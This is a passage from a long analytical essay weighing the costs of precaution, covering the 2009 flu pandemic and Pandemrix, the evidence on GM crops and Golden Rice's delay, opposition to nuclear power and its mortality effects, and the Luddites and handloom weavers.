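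In 2012 a team led from the CDC estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. That is about 15 times the number of confirmed deaths and similar to the number of people who die of seasonal flu in a year. But the team estimated that 80% of the dead were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills old people. Someone who dies with 40 years left to live loses five times as many years as someone who had eight left. So the forecast of a global pandemic was right. Fears of another 1918 were wrong, and so were claims that the pandemic was trivial or fake.

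One vaccine, Pandemrix, made by the British company GlaxoSmithKline, did unexpected harm. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported a rise in narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep, among children and teenagers who had received it. A Finnish study found that vaccinated people aged four to 19 had about 13 times the risk of the unvaccinated, or roughly one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated. In England the figure was about one in 55,000. Publicity may have led doctors to diagnose vaccinated children sooner, which would exaggerate the difference, but several countries found a similar pattern. In Beijing narcolepsy also rose after the pandemic among people who had mostly not been vaccinated, so the virus may have contributed to some cases.

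Regulators could not have detected a risk this small in trials of a few thousand people. They also had a good reason to approve Pandemrix, because its adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, made scarce vaccine go further. But by the time most children received it, it was clear that the flu was mild for most healthy children, so they had less to gain from a new vaccine than officials had expected in the spring. In July 2011 European regulators advised doctors not to give Pandemrix to anyone under 20 unless they needed protection against H1N1 and the ordinary seasonal vaccine was unavailable.

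## Counting the cost of precaution: genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding one from another species. If a GM crop poisoned people, hospital records might show it, but they would not show the harm done by keeping a useful crop out of the fields. Vaccines present the same difficulty. Doctors can identify children harmed by a vaccine, but if regulators refuse one and people die for lack of it, nobody knows which of the dead it would have saved.

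The net benefit of a precaution is the harm it prevents minus the benefits people go without. If the precaution delays a product, the lost benefit is roughly the product's yearly benefit times the years of delay it causes. Suppose a new crop would save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 30,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting a year for a test that would reveal the defect would lose 950 lives on average (0.95 × 1,000) and save 1,500 (0.05 × 30,000), so the wait is worthwhile. If the test finds nothing, waiting a second year would lose another 1,000 lives and prevent no harm.

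American farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and the crops now cover about 200 million hectares worldwide. Most have one or both of two traits. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray it over the whole field.

Proving that GM food is safe to eat would answer only one of at least five objections that opponents have made. They have also argued that the crops harm wildlife, that they encourage spraying and breed resistant weeds, that they give a few companies control over seed, and that shoppers have a right to avoid GM food.

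### Four studies behind the alarm

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that protects plants against insects. The institute suspended Pusztai, and many people suspected a cover-up.

Stanley Ewen and Pusztai published some of the results in *The Lancet* in 1999. They had fed groups of six rats GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the snowdrop protein added for ten days. They found changes in the gut lining and attributed some of them to the genetic modification itself rather than the protein. Including the added-protein diet was a sensible way to separate these two causes, but the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in composition, and the groups were very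 small. A Royal Society review found the work too flawed to support any conclusion. In 2007 other researchers fed rats GM rice containing the snowdrop protein for 90 days. They found some differences but considered none harmful, and said their design could not establish that the rice was safe.

The alarm about monarch butterflies began in 1999, when John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and put monarch caterpillars on them. After four days, 44% of the caterpillars had died, compared with none on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. This showed that the pollen could kill monarchs, but the researchers had judged the dose by eye and had not measured how much pollen caterpillars encounter outdoors. Field studies published in 2001 found that pollen from the main types of Bt maize did little harm at normal densities. One type, Event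 176, was much more poisonous, but farmers grew it on less than 2% of the maize area and it soon left the market. A later study of longer exposure estimated that the pollen killed an extra 0.6% of monarch caterpillars.

GM crops may have harmed monarchs in another way. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grew among the crops of the American Midwest until farmers began spraying glyphosate over whole fields. One team estimated that the region lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still dispute how much this loss contributed to the butterflies' decline, but it is a more plausible cause than the pollen.

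StarLink was a Bt maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. In September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells, and food companies recalled nearly 300 products. Government scientists examined 28 people whose reported symptoms could have been allergic, tested blood from 17 of them, and found no antibodies to the protein. The test was imperfect, so this was weak evidence of safety, but no one has confirmed a case of StarLink allergy. The alarm about illness was probably false, but critics were right that companies could not keep animal feed out of human food.

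In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats with huge tumours. His team had studied 200 rats for two years, testing herbicide-tolerant maize, the weedkiller Roundup, and both together. Each sex had nine treated groups of ten rats but only one untreated group of ten. Up to 70% of females died early in some treated groups, compared with 20% of untreated females. But this strain of rat often develops tumours in old age. If half of untreated females normally died early, a group of ten would still lose two or fewer about one time in 18, and all nine treatments would then look dangerous by comparison.

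The journal found no fraud but retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive. Séralini's supporters objected, with some reason, that journals do not usually retract papers for being inconclusive. Another journal republished it in 2014. A European team provided a better answer in 2019. Its two-year study of the same maize used 50 rats of each sex in each group and found no harmful effects.

### The evidence on safety and yield

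The most thorough review of GM crops is the 2016 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Besides reviewing animal experiments, it compared North Americans, who had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with western Europeans, who had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergy had not diverged in a way that pointed to GM food. Like the cancer registries for mobile phones, this comparison can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

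Later evidence is consistent with this. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines, told a 2026 workshop for judges that data from 2016 to 2025 had confirmed no adverse health effects. ISAAA promotes GM crops and ran the workshop with an industry group, so the European rat study is better evidence.

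A new gene can still make a particular plant dangerous. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed. Tests showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts would react to the beans, so the company abandoned the crop. That precaution cost little and averted a real harm. It is a good reason to test each new crop, but not to refuse them all.

In 2014, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. Most of the yield gain came from insect-resistant crops, the only ones that clearly reduced pesticide use. But the National Academies found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster.

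These results are compatible. A Bt gene protects crops that insects would have eaten, but doesn't make the plants grow more. American farmers already controlled insects fairly well, while many Indian cotton growers did not, which fits Klümper and Qaim's finding of larger gains in developing countries. Some of their 22% gain may be due to better farming, since better farmers often adopt new seed first. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender reduced this problem in 2023 by comparing whole countries and crops before and after GM varieties became available. They also found higher yields, especially in poor countries, and estimated that bans on cultivation had limited the worldwide gain to a third of what was possible.

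### What the critics got right

Critics correctly warned that weeds and insects would become resistant, as Carson had warned about insecticides. Scientists have found glyphosate resistance in more than 50 weed species, though not all of it arose in GM fields. By 2020 they had also recorded 26 cases in which insects became resistant enough to make a Bt crop less effective. Regulators required many growers to plant some ordinary crops nearby so that susceptible insects could survive and breed with resistant ones. This slowed resistance where farmers complied.

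The effect on spraying depends on the trait. A study of American farms from 1998 to 2011 found that growers of Bt maize used 11% less insecticide than other maize growers, while growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more weedkiller than other soybean growers. As weeds became resistant, seed companies introduced crops that also tolerate older weedkillers such as dicamba. In 2017 drifting dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of American soybeans.

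The objection to corporate control is also well founded. Companies patent GM seed and forbid farmers to save it for the next year. Between 1990 and 2020, American prices for seed of the main GM crops rose by 463%, while the prices farmers received for crops rose by 56%. Farmers kept buying because the seed was still profitable, and Klümper and Qaim's profit figure allows for its higher price. Depending on a few suppliers is still dangerous, but governments can address that through patent and competition law without treating the food as unsafe.

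People who want to avoid GM food for religious or political reasons do not have to prove that it is harmful. Labels let them avoid it at much lower cost than a ban. When Vermont required labels in 2016, opposition to GM food there fell by about 19% compared with the rest of the United States, although companies had feared that a label would look like a warning.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, drought and poor harvests left two to three million Zambians needing food aid. The United States offered maize that included GM grain, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it poison. A delegation of Zambian scientists who had visited several countries supported the refusal because they thought the evidence of safety was inconclusive.

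Some of Zambia's reasons for refusing the maize were better than others. Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do, so American experience did not fully settle whether it was safe for them. Farmers might also have planted the grain, and European buyers might then have rejected Zambian exports. But milling the maize into flour would have prevented planting, and several neighbouring countries accepted it on that condition. The speculative risk from eating the maize for one season was a poor reason to refuse it when people were hungry.

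How much harm the refusal did depends on what replaced the maize. The World Food Programme found other food, though late and in smaller amounts than it wanted. Nobody has established how many people died as a result, and counting everyone who needed aid as a victim would mean assuming that none of them got any. The decision was reckless because officials could not know that enough other food would arrive.

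### Pricing the delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the most famous example of a benefit that people may have lost. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists in Europe added genes that made the grain produce beta-carotene too, which turned it yellow. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

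*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated in five steps what a ten-year delay had cost India.

1. Vitamin A deficiency cost India about 2.3 million "disability-adjusted life years" a year. This unit counts years lost to early death and, at a lower weight, years lived in ill health.
2. Golden Rice would eventually save about 204,000 of these a year, or 9%. The figure comes from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study.
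3. Farmers could have begun planting in 2002, use would have spread gradually, and the benefits would have continued for ever. Discounted at 3% a year, so that later benefits count for less, they were worth 5.57 million life-years in 2002.
4. If planting began in 2012 instead, the same benefits would all come ten years later. Discounting for those years multiplies the total by 0.744, which leaves 4.14 million.
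5. The difference is about 1.42 million life-years. Without discounting it is 2.04 million, or ten years at 204,000.

Wesseler and Zilberman describe this as the loss "over the past decade", but part of it would fall later, because use would have spread gradually after 2002 and a late start also postpones the years of full benefit. Some people have since misreported the figure as 1.4 million lives. If a young child's death counts as about 30 discounted years, 1.42 million life-years would equal at most about 47,000 deaths.

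They then estimated how much harm the government must have feared from the rice. Valuing each life-year at $500, and after subtracting about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding, they put the value of introducing it in 2002 at $2.76 billion. The government could instead wait for information that would take ten years on average to arrive and had a 50% chance of clearing the rice. Discounting for the wait leaves 77% of the value, so waiting was worth 0.5 × 0.77 × $2.76 billion, or about $1.07 billion. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the government put the possible harm at more than the difference, $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman call this figure an indicator of the opposition's "economic power", but they inferred it from the delay and did not measure anything campaigners did. If there was no finished rice to approve, the delay is not evidence that the government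 feared it.

The starting date therefore matters most. The table uses the undiscounted figures.

| Earliest year farmers could have planted a good variety | Delay by 2012 | Life-years lost at the assumed uptake | Life-years lost at half that uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 years | 2.04 million | 1.02 million |
| 2007 | 5 years | 1.02 million | 0.51 million |
| 2012 or later | None | None | None |

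The assumed uptake and health benefit could also be too low. In the earlier study's optimistic scenario, the figure rises from $1.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

### Was the rice ready?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover called the claim that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). The technical record supports them. The first version had at most 1.7 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This wrongly assumed that the child got none from other food, but the low beta-carotene content was a real weakness. In 2005 scientists replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and reached 37 micrograms per gram, which answered the objection.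 The study behind Wesseler and Zilberman's benefit figures dates from 2008, so they probably assumed that the 2002 rice contained more beta-carotene than it did.

Breeders then had to cross the new trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow, and they began with a version called GR2-R. Its average yield in Philippine trials in 2012–13 was disappointing, according to a statement from the International Rice Research Institute that the campaign group GMWatch republished. Indian scientists had worse results when they bred the same version into Swarna, a very popular Indian variety. *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) reports that plants with two copies of the new genes grew 47 cm tall instead of 91 cm and yielded 64% less grain, because the inserted DNA had landed in the middle of a gene that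 helps control growth. Regulators and campaigners did not cause this problem, and farmers would not have planted such rice.

Another version, GR2E, solved the problem. According to *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines*, it grew normally in three Asian varieties.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their critics in *Golden Rice* that regulation had itself slowed the technical work. Regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately and at great expense, so breeders commit to one version instead of developing several at once. This is a good explanation for the years lost on GR2-R, because breeders working on all six available versions would probably have found a sound one sooner. It doesn't explain the low beta-carotene before 2005. Wesseler and Zilberman also cite the support of more than 100 Nobel laureates, but that support isn't evidence of when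 the rice was ready.

Opposition did cause some delay. Vandals destroyed a Philippine trial of Golden Rice in August 2013, and Wesseler and Zilberman say that heavy domestic opposition kept India from even considering the rice. But STEPS Centre's *Golden Rice and the GM crop debate* is right that blaming excessive regulation alone is misleading.

Uptake of Golden Rice is also uncertain. Stone and Glover surveyed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers and concluded that growers might need to be paid to plant it, while many families with deficient children had no rice land. Those families could still buy the rice if shops sold it cheaply. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports that researchers in Manila found people more willing to accept the rice if they expected it to be easy to buy. No trial has shown that it improves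 the health of malnourished children. A Chinese study found that children absorbed its beta-carotene well, but those children were well fed, and the journal later retracted the paper over ethical failings. Other nutrition programmes cut vitamin A deficiency among Philippine children from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, leaving less deficiency there for the rice to reduce.

### The courts and the new European law

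The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. Greenpeace, the farmer and scientist network MASIPAG, and others asked the courts to stop it. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit and granted a "writ of kalikasan", a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The ruling also covered a Bt aubergine. The order was to last until the developers had settled all safety, health and legal questions, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. The ruling comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because opponents did not have to show that the rice was harmful.

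The court modified its ruling that August, and the government's rice institute, PhilRice, appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Opposition is much easier to blame for this delay than for the one whose cost Wesseler and Zilberman estimated, because by 2024 the rice had a permit and farmers were already growing it. In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG objected to that one too, citing weak safeguards and risks to health, crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods.

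The European Union has moved the other way. On 17 June 2026 its parliament adopted a law on "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. The law will apply from 2028.

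Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot use the easier route, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The evidence on resistant weeds and spraying supports excluding the weedkiller-tolerant plants. The case for excluding insecticidal plants is weaker, since Bt crops have reduced insecticide use.

Critics say the law goes too far. Robinson and Antoniou (2026) argue in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* that its criteria are not enough to show that an edited plant could have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports complaints from others that the law takes away minimum rights from consumers, plant breeders and food companies. These critics have a point about consumer choice. Seed from the edited plants that count as conventional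 must be labelled, but food made from them need not be, so shoppers will not know when they are eating it.

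## Counting the cost of a movement's success: opposition to nuclear power

Golden Rice might have saved lives if farmers had been able to grow it sooner. Some supporters of nuclear power make a similar but much larger accusation against its opponents. They say that protesters stopped companies from building reactors, that power stations burned coal instead, and that the smoke killed far more people than reactors ever have.

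This accusation needs separate evidence that the movement caused the reactors to close or go unbuilt, and that whatever replaced them was worse. Suppose a reactor would save 200 lives a year by replacing coal. If it would certainly have run without the protests, then by stopping it the protests caused 200 deaths a year. If the company was already 80% likely to cancel it and the protests raised that to 90%, they caused 20 deaths a year on average. If demand for electricity fell so far that nobody burned the coal either, they caused none.

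### What the movements claimed

Nuclear power was popular at first. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) cites a 1956 poll in which 69% of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices to persuade electricity companies that the technology was ready. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these plants, but orders surged. Organised opposition grew at the same time.

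In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. They feared radiation, and the winegrowers also thought steam from the cooling towers would shade their vineyards. The reactor was never built. Two years later about 2,000 people occupied a site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. In NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, a former member of the group behind the protest lists its concerns, including radiation from normal operation, a major accident, the cost of construction, the lack of a safe way to dispose of waste, and the spread of nuclear weapons. The group wanted renewable energy instead.

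On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Around 144,000 people left the area over five days. But according to an official history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine and fewer than 20 curies escaped. Researchers found no increase in cancer over the next two decades that they could attribute to the accident.

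The German movement had the most political success. It helped found the Green party, which joined the federal government in 1998 and agreed with the electricity companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut eight of Germany's 17 reactors that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

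The movement's claims have a mixed record. Critics were right that a meltdown was more likely than officials thought. Before Three Mile Island, the regulator and the industry had considered an accident that severe nearly incredible. The critics were also right about costs. Seabrook's owners expected to build two reactors for less than $1 billion, but they finished only one, for $6.2 billion, according to WVCB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* (2015).

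Critics were right that the American government had no workable plan for nuclear waste. In 1970 it chose an abandoned salt mine in Kansas without studying the geology thoroughly, and it dropped the site two years later because the objections to it were sound. The country still has no permanent repository for its spent fuel. But stored waste has done little harm so far. The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) reports that nobody is known to have died from a radiation leak at an American nuclear plant since an explosion at a test reactor killed three people in 1961.

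The warning about weapons applies mainly to plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Closing ordinary power stations in Germany, which has no weapons programme, does little to reduce this danger.

### Did opposition stop the reactors?

The American nuclear industry began to decline before the Three Mile Island accident, though many people date the decline from it. By September 1974, 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants were at least a year behind schedule. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* counts 70 reactors that electricity companies had deferred by then and nine they had cancelled. From 1975 to 1978 the companies ordered only 11 or 13 more, depending on the count, and they ordered none in the years after the accident.

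Koomey and Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, blame the reactor cancellations mainly on economics. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to about 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Power companies normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates also rose to about 20% around 1980. By 1979, companies had already cancelled about 40% of the reactors they would eventually cancel.

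Given these dates, the accident cannot have started the decline, but the movement was active well before 1979. The movement's supporters and opponents both point to a 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which made regulators examine environmental effects more fully. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* argues that the ruling delayed every American plant on order or under construction. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 7*, adds that objectors at licensing hearings filed motions to delay plants until their owners gave up.

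The records of delay only partly support this. *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, published in Resources, reports that in mid-1969, before the mass protests, 22 of 53 large nuclear units were already late, compared with 14 of 113 fossil-fuel units. In an NRC table of delays in 1973, poor labour productivity accounts for 84 months, summed across the affected plants, and late equipment for 68. Regulatory changes account for 23 months and legal challenges for nine, together about an eighth of all the delay in the table. However, a table of construction delays may miss the time companies lost before they could start building.

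Opposition and economic problems also made each other worse. A company that borrows steadily to build a plant pays interest on the average dollar for half the construction time. If building takes ten years instead of four, the final bill is about 16% higher at 5% interest and 52% higher at 15%. A lawsuit that causes the delay therefore adds much more to the bill when interest rates are high, and no calculation can divide the extra cost neatly between the lawsuit and the rates. Companies had also made themselves vulnerable by starting some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, so each new rule meant rebuilding.

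Some of the new rules were also necessary. Better operator training after Three Mile Island cost money, but it was needed to run reactors safely.

Opposition was probably a smaller cause of most American plant cancellations than falling demand and expensive borrowing. But it was decisive in some cases. New York State refused to help plan for an emergency at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the finished reactor never entered commercial service. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a plant they had already built. The evidence is clearest for Germany in 2011, because its reactors were running and paid for, and the government closed them for political reasons.

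### What replaced the closed reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the closure of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants and used it to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They estimated that German coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft gave a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and estimated about 1,100 deaths a year.

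The closures would be justified on safety grounds only if the accidents they prevented would have cost more than that on average. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released very large amounts of radiation in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one such accident every 1,000 years. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at around €180 billion, which is €0.18 billion a year when spread over 1,000 years. Two accidents are too few to give a precise rate, but the true rate is unlikely to be more than about four times as high. Even at that higher rate, an accident in Germany would have to cost several times as much as Fukushima to justify the closures.

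In Japan, electricity prices rose when the country stopped its reactors and imported more fuel, and they rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared deaths in cold weather across regions where prices had risen by different amounts. They concluded that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

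Judging the shutdown requires comparing the deaths it caused with the deaths a second accident might have caused, because it was meant to prevent another accident and could not undo the first. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* instead emphasises that the shutdown's estimated toll exceeds the number of deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. The government could also have reduced that toll by subsidising heating. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

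Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied what happened after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shut five reactors in 1985. Its coal plants replaced the lost electricity unit for unit. Severnini compared counties where coal plants increased their output with counties where they did not. Where airborne particles rose above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, babies weighed about 134 grams less on average. Severnini found no statistically significant effect in counties where pollution rose by a similar amount but stayed below that level.

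The replacement power was so dirty partly because a drought had reduced the company's hydroelectric output. The reactors also had serious faults. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at the Browns Ferry plant in four years, and a review of the Sequoyah plant found that its reactors could not be shut down safely in an accident. Closing the reactors did the harm that Severnini measured, but running them unrepaired would not have been safe.

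The largest estimate is global. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors generated by the deaths that other fuels would have caused per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). Their central figures, from European research, were 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear electricity and gas the rest.

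They also estimate that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths. At 0.074 deaths per TWh, that implies an output of about 66,000 TWh. The table uses that output to recalculate the result with different replacement fuels. The low and high columns use the ends of their ranges for the harm from air pollution.

| What would have replaced nuclear power | Deaths prevented, low harm | Central estimate | Deaths prevented, high harm |
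|---|---|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 450,000 | 1.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Half coal, half gas | 250,000 | 1.0 million | 4.1 million |
| All gas | 40,000 | 180,000 | 740,000 |

The figures vary by a factor of 180, but all are positive. It is reasonable to assume that coal replaced nuclear power for much of the period. For example, when Wisconsin regulators rejected the Tyrone 2 reactor in 1974, they ordered the company to study a coal plant instead, according to Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects*. But they rejected the reactor partly because demand was growing too slowly, so some of the electricity might never have been needed.

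*Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues, 2013) disputed the analysis, arguing that energy efficiency and renewables could displace emissions more effectively than reactors. Kharecha and Hansen's *Response to Comment* replied that only another continuous source of power could readily replace coal and gas. Kharecha and Hansen are more convincing about the past, since renewables other than hydropower supplied just 2% of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. Their reply is a weaker guide to the future, because wind, solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since 2013.

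Their 1.84 million is an estimate of the deaths that existing reactors prevented. It can't be used as the death toll of the anti-nuclear movement, because those reactors were built despite the opposition. To estimate that toll, we would need to know how many more reactors would have run without the movement, and nobody has a reliable figure.

### The best defence of the movement

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed that the worst fears about nuclear accidents were realistic. The Soviet reactor exploded during a test and had no containment building to hold in the radiation. Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations committee that attributed 43 deaths conclusively to radiation by 2006. That figure counts only deaths that doctors could trace. Projections of future cancers, based on the doses people received, range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. Even the larger numbers would be hard to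 detect among the millions of cancers that Europeans get anyway. Adding 60,000 deaths would barely change the comparison with coal, but that number exceeds the smallest benefit in the table for replacing gas.

The industry replied that Western reactors were safer, and their containment buildings were a real advantage. But Fukushima was in a rich democracy and used an American design. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but had not strengthened the plant's defences by 2011. The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. The two plants are better evidence for the critics' complaint about complacent owners than for the claim that no reactor can be safe.

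Critics may also have helped to make reactors safer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC found that similar malfunctions at other plants had gone unheeded. It tightened operator training, put at least two inspectors at each site and began to study how small failures could lead to large accidents. The accident prompted most of these reforms, but public pressure made them harder to avoid. Although nobody has measured how many accidents the reforms prevented, if they prevented any, the low death rate from nuclear power is partly the critics' achievement. Citing that rate as proof that the critics had no reason to worry would then be an example of the preparedness paradox.

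The movement also supported renewable energy when it was expensive. In 2000 the German government that agreed the phase-out also began guaranteeing high prices for wind and solar power. The resulting demand helped manufacturers to expand and cut the price of solar panels for everyone. Jarvis and colleagues do not count any of this as a benefit of the closures. But Germany could have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors, closing its coal plants first. Supporters of the phase-out would have to show that the subsidies were politically impossible without it. That is hard to argue for the 2011 closures, because the subsidies were already 11 years old.

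### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since changed course. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and President Trump ordered American regulators to license reactors faster and reconsider their assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor that month. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had run since the Fukushima disaster. The same month the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake, but its reactors remained closed.

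Such reversals are poor evidence that the original alarm was false. Governments were responding to climate change, the loss of Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine and rising demand for electricity. The benefits of nuclear power also differ from those in the historical studies. A reactor that keeps a coal plant from running still saves many lives. But a new reactor that opens in the late 2030s may mostly replace gas, wind or solar power, and would then prevent far fewer deaths per unit of electricity.

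## Judging an alarm that keeps returning: machines and jobs

People have been warning for more than two centuries that machines will take their jobs, and they have meant at least three different things by it. The first is that a new machine will put particular workers out of work or cut their pay. The second is that wages in general will lag behind output for decades. The third, and most frightening, is that machines will eventually do so much that there will not be enough work for everyone. The first can be true when the third is false, and whether a warning came true often depends on which workers someone counts, where they live and how long a period is considered.

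### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites, who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817, were mostly making the first claim. Binfield (2004) describes them as skilled textile workers who objected when employers used machines and untrained labour to cut wages and make shoddy goods. In Nottinghamshire the machines were often a minor part of the dispute. A magistrate there wrote in February 1812 that in many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work before the attacks began, and that the main motive was resentment of employers who paid less than the usual price (The National Archives, *Why did the Luddites protest?*). War with France had also closed export markets, and food was expensive.

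In Yorkshire, the machine itself threatened the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. The new shearing frame let less skilled workers do the job. Machine-breaking became punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities executed 17 men the following year.

In March 1812 a handbill signed "An Old Weaver" appeared in Manchester. It argued that machines made cloth cheaper, that cheaper cloth sold better, and that more work in one branch of the trade created more work in the others. It said weavers and spinners had the least right to complain, because four times as many of them had jobs as before the machines.

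This was a fair account of the previous 30 years. Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so the cheap yarn created more work for them. Many former spinners took up weaving, and in the best years weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

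But the forecast was badly wrong. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over eight in 1820 and about six in 1830. Adjusted for prices, their pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

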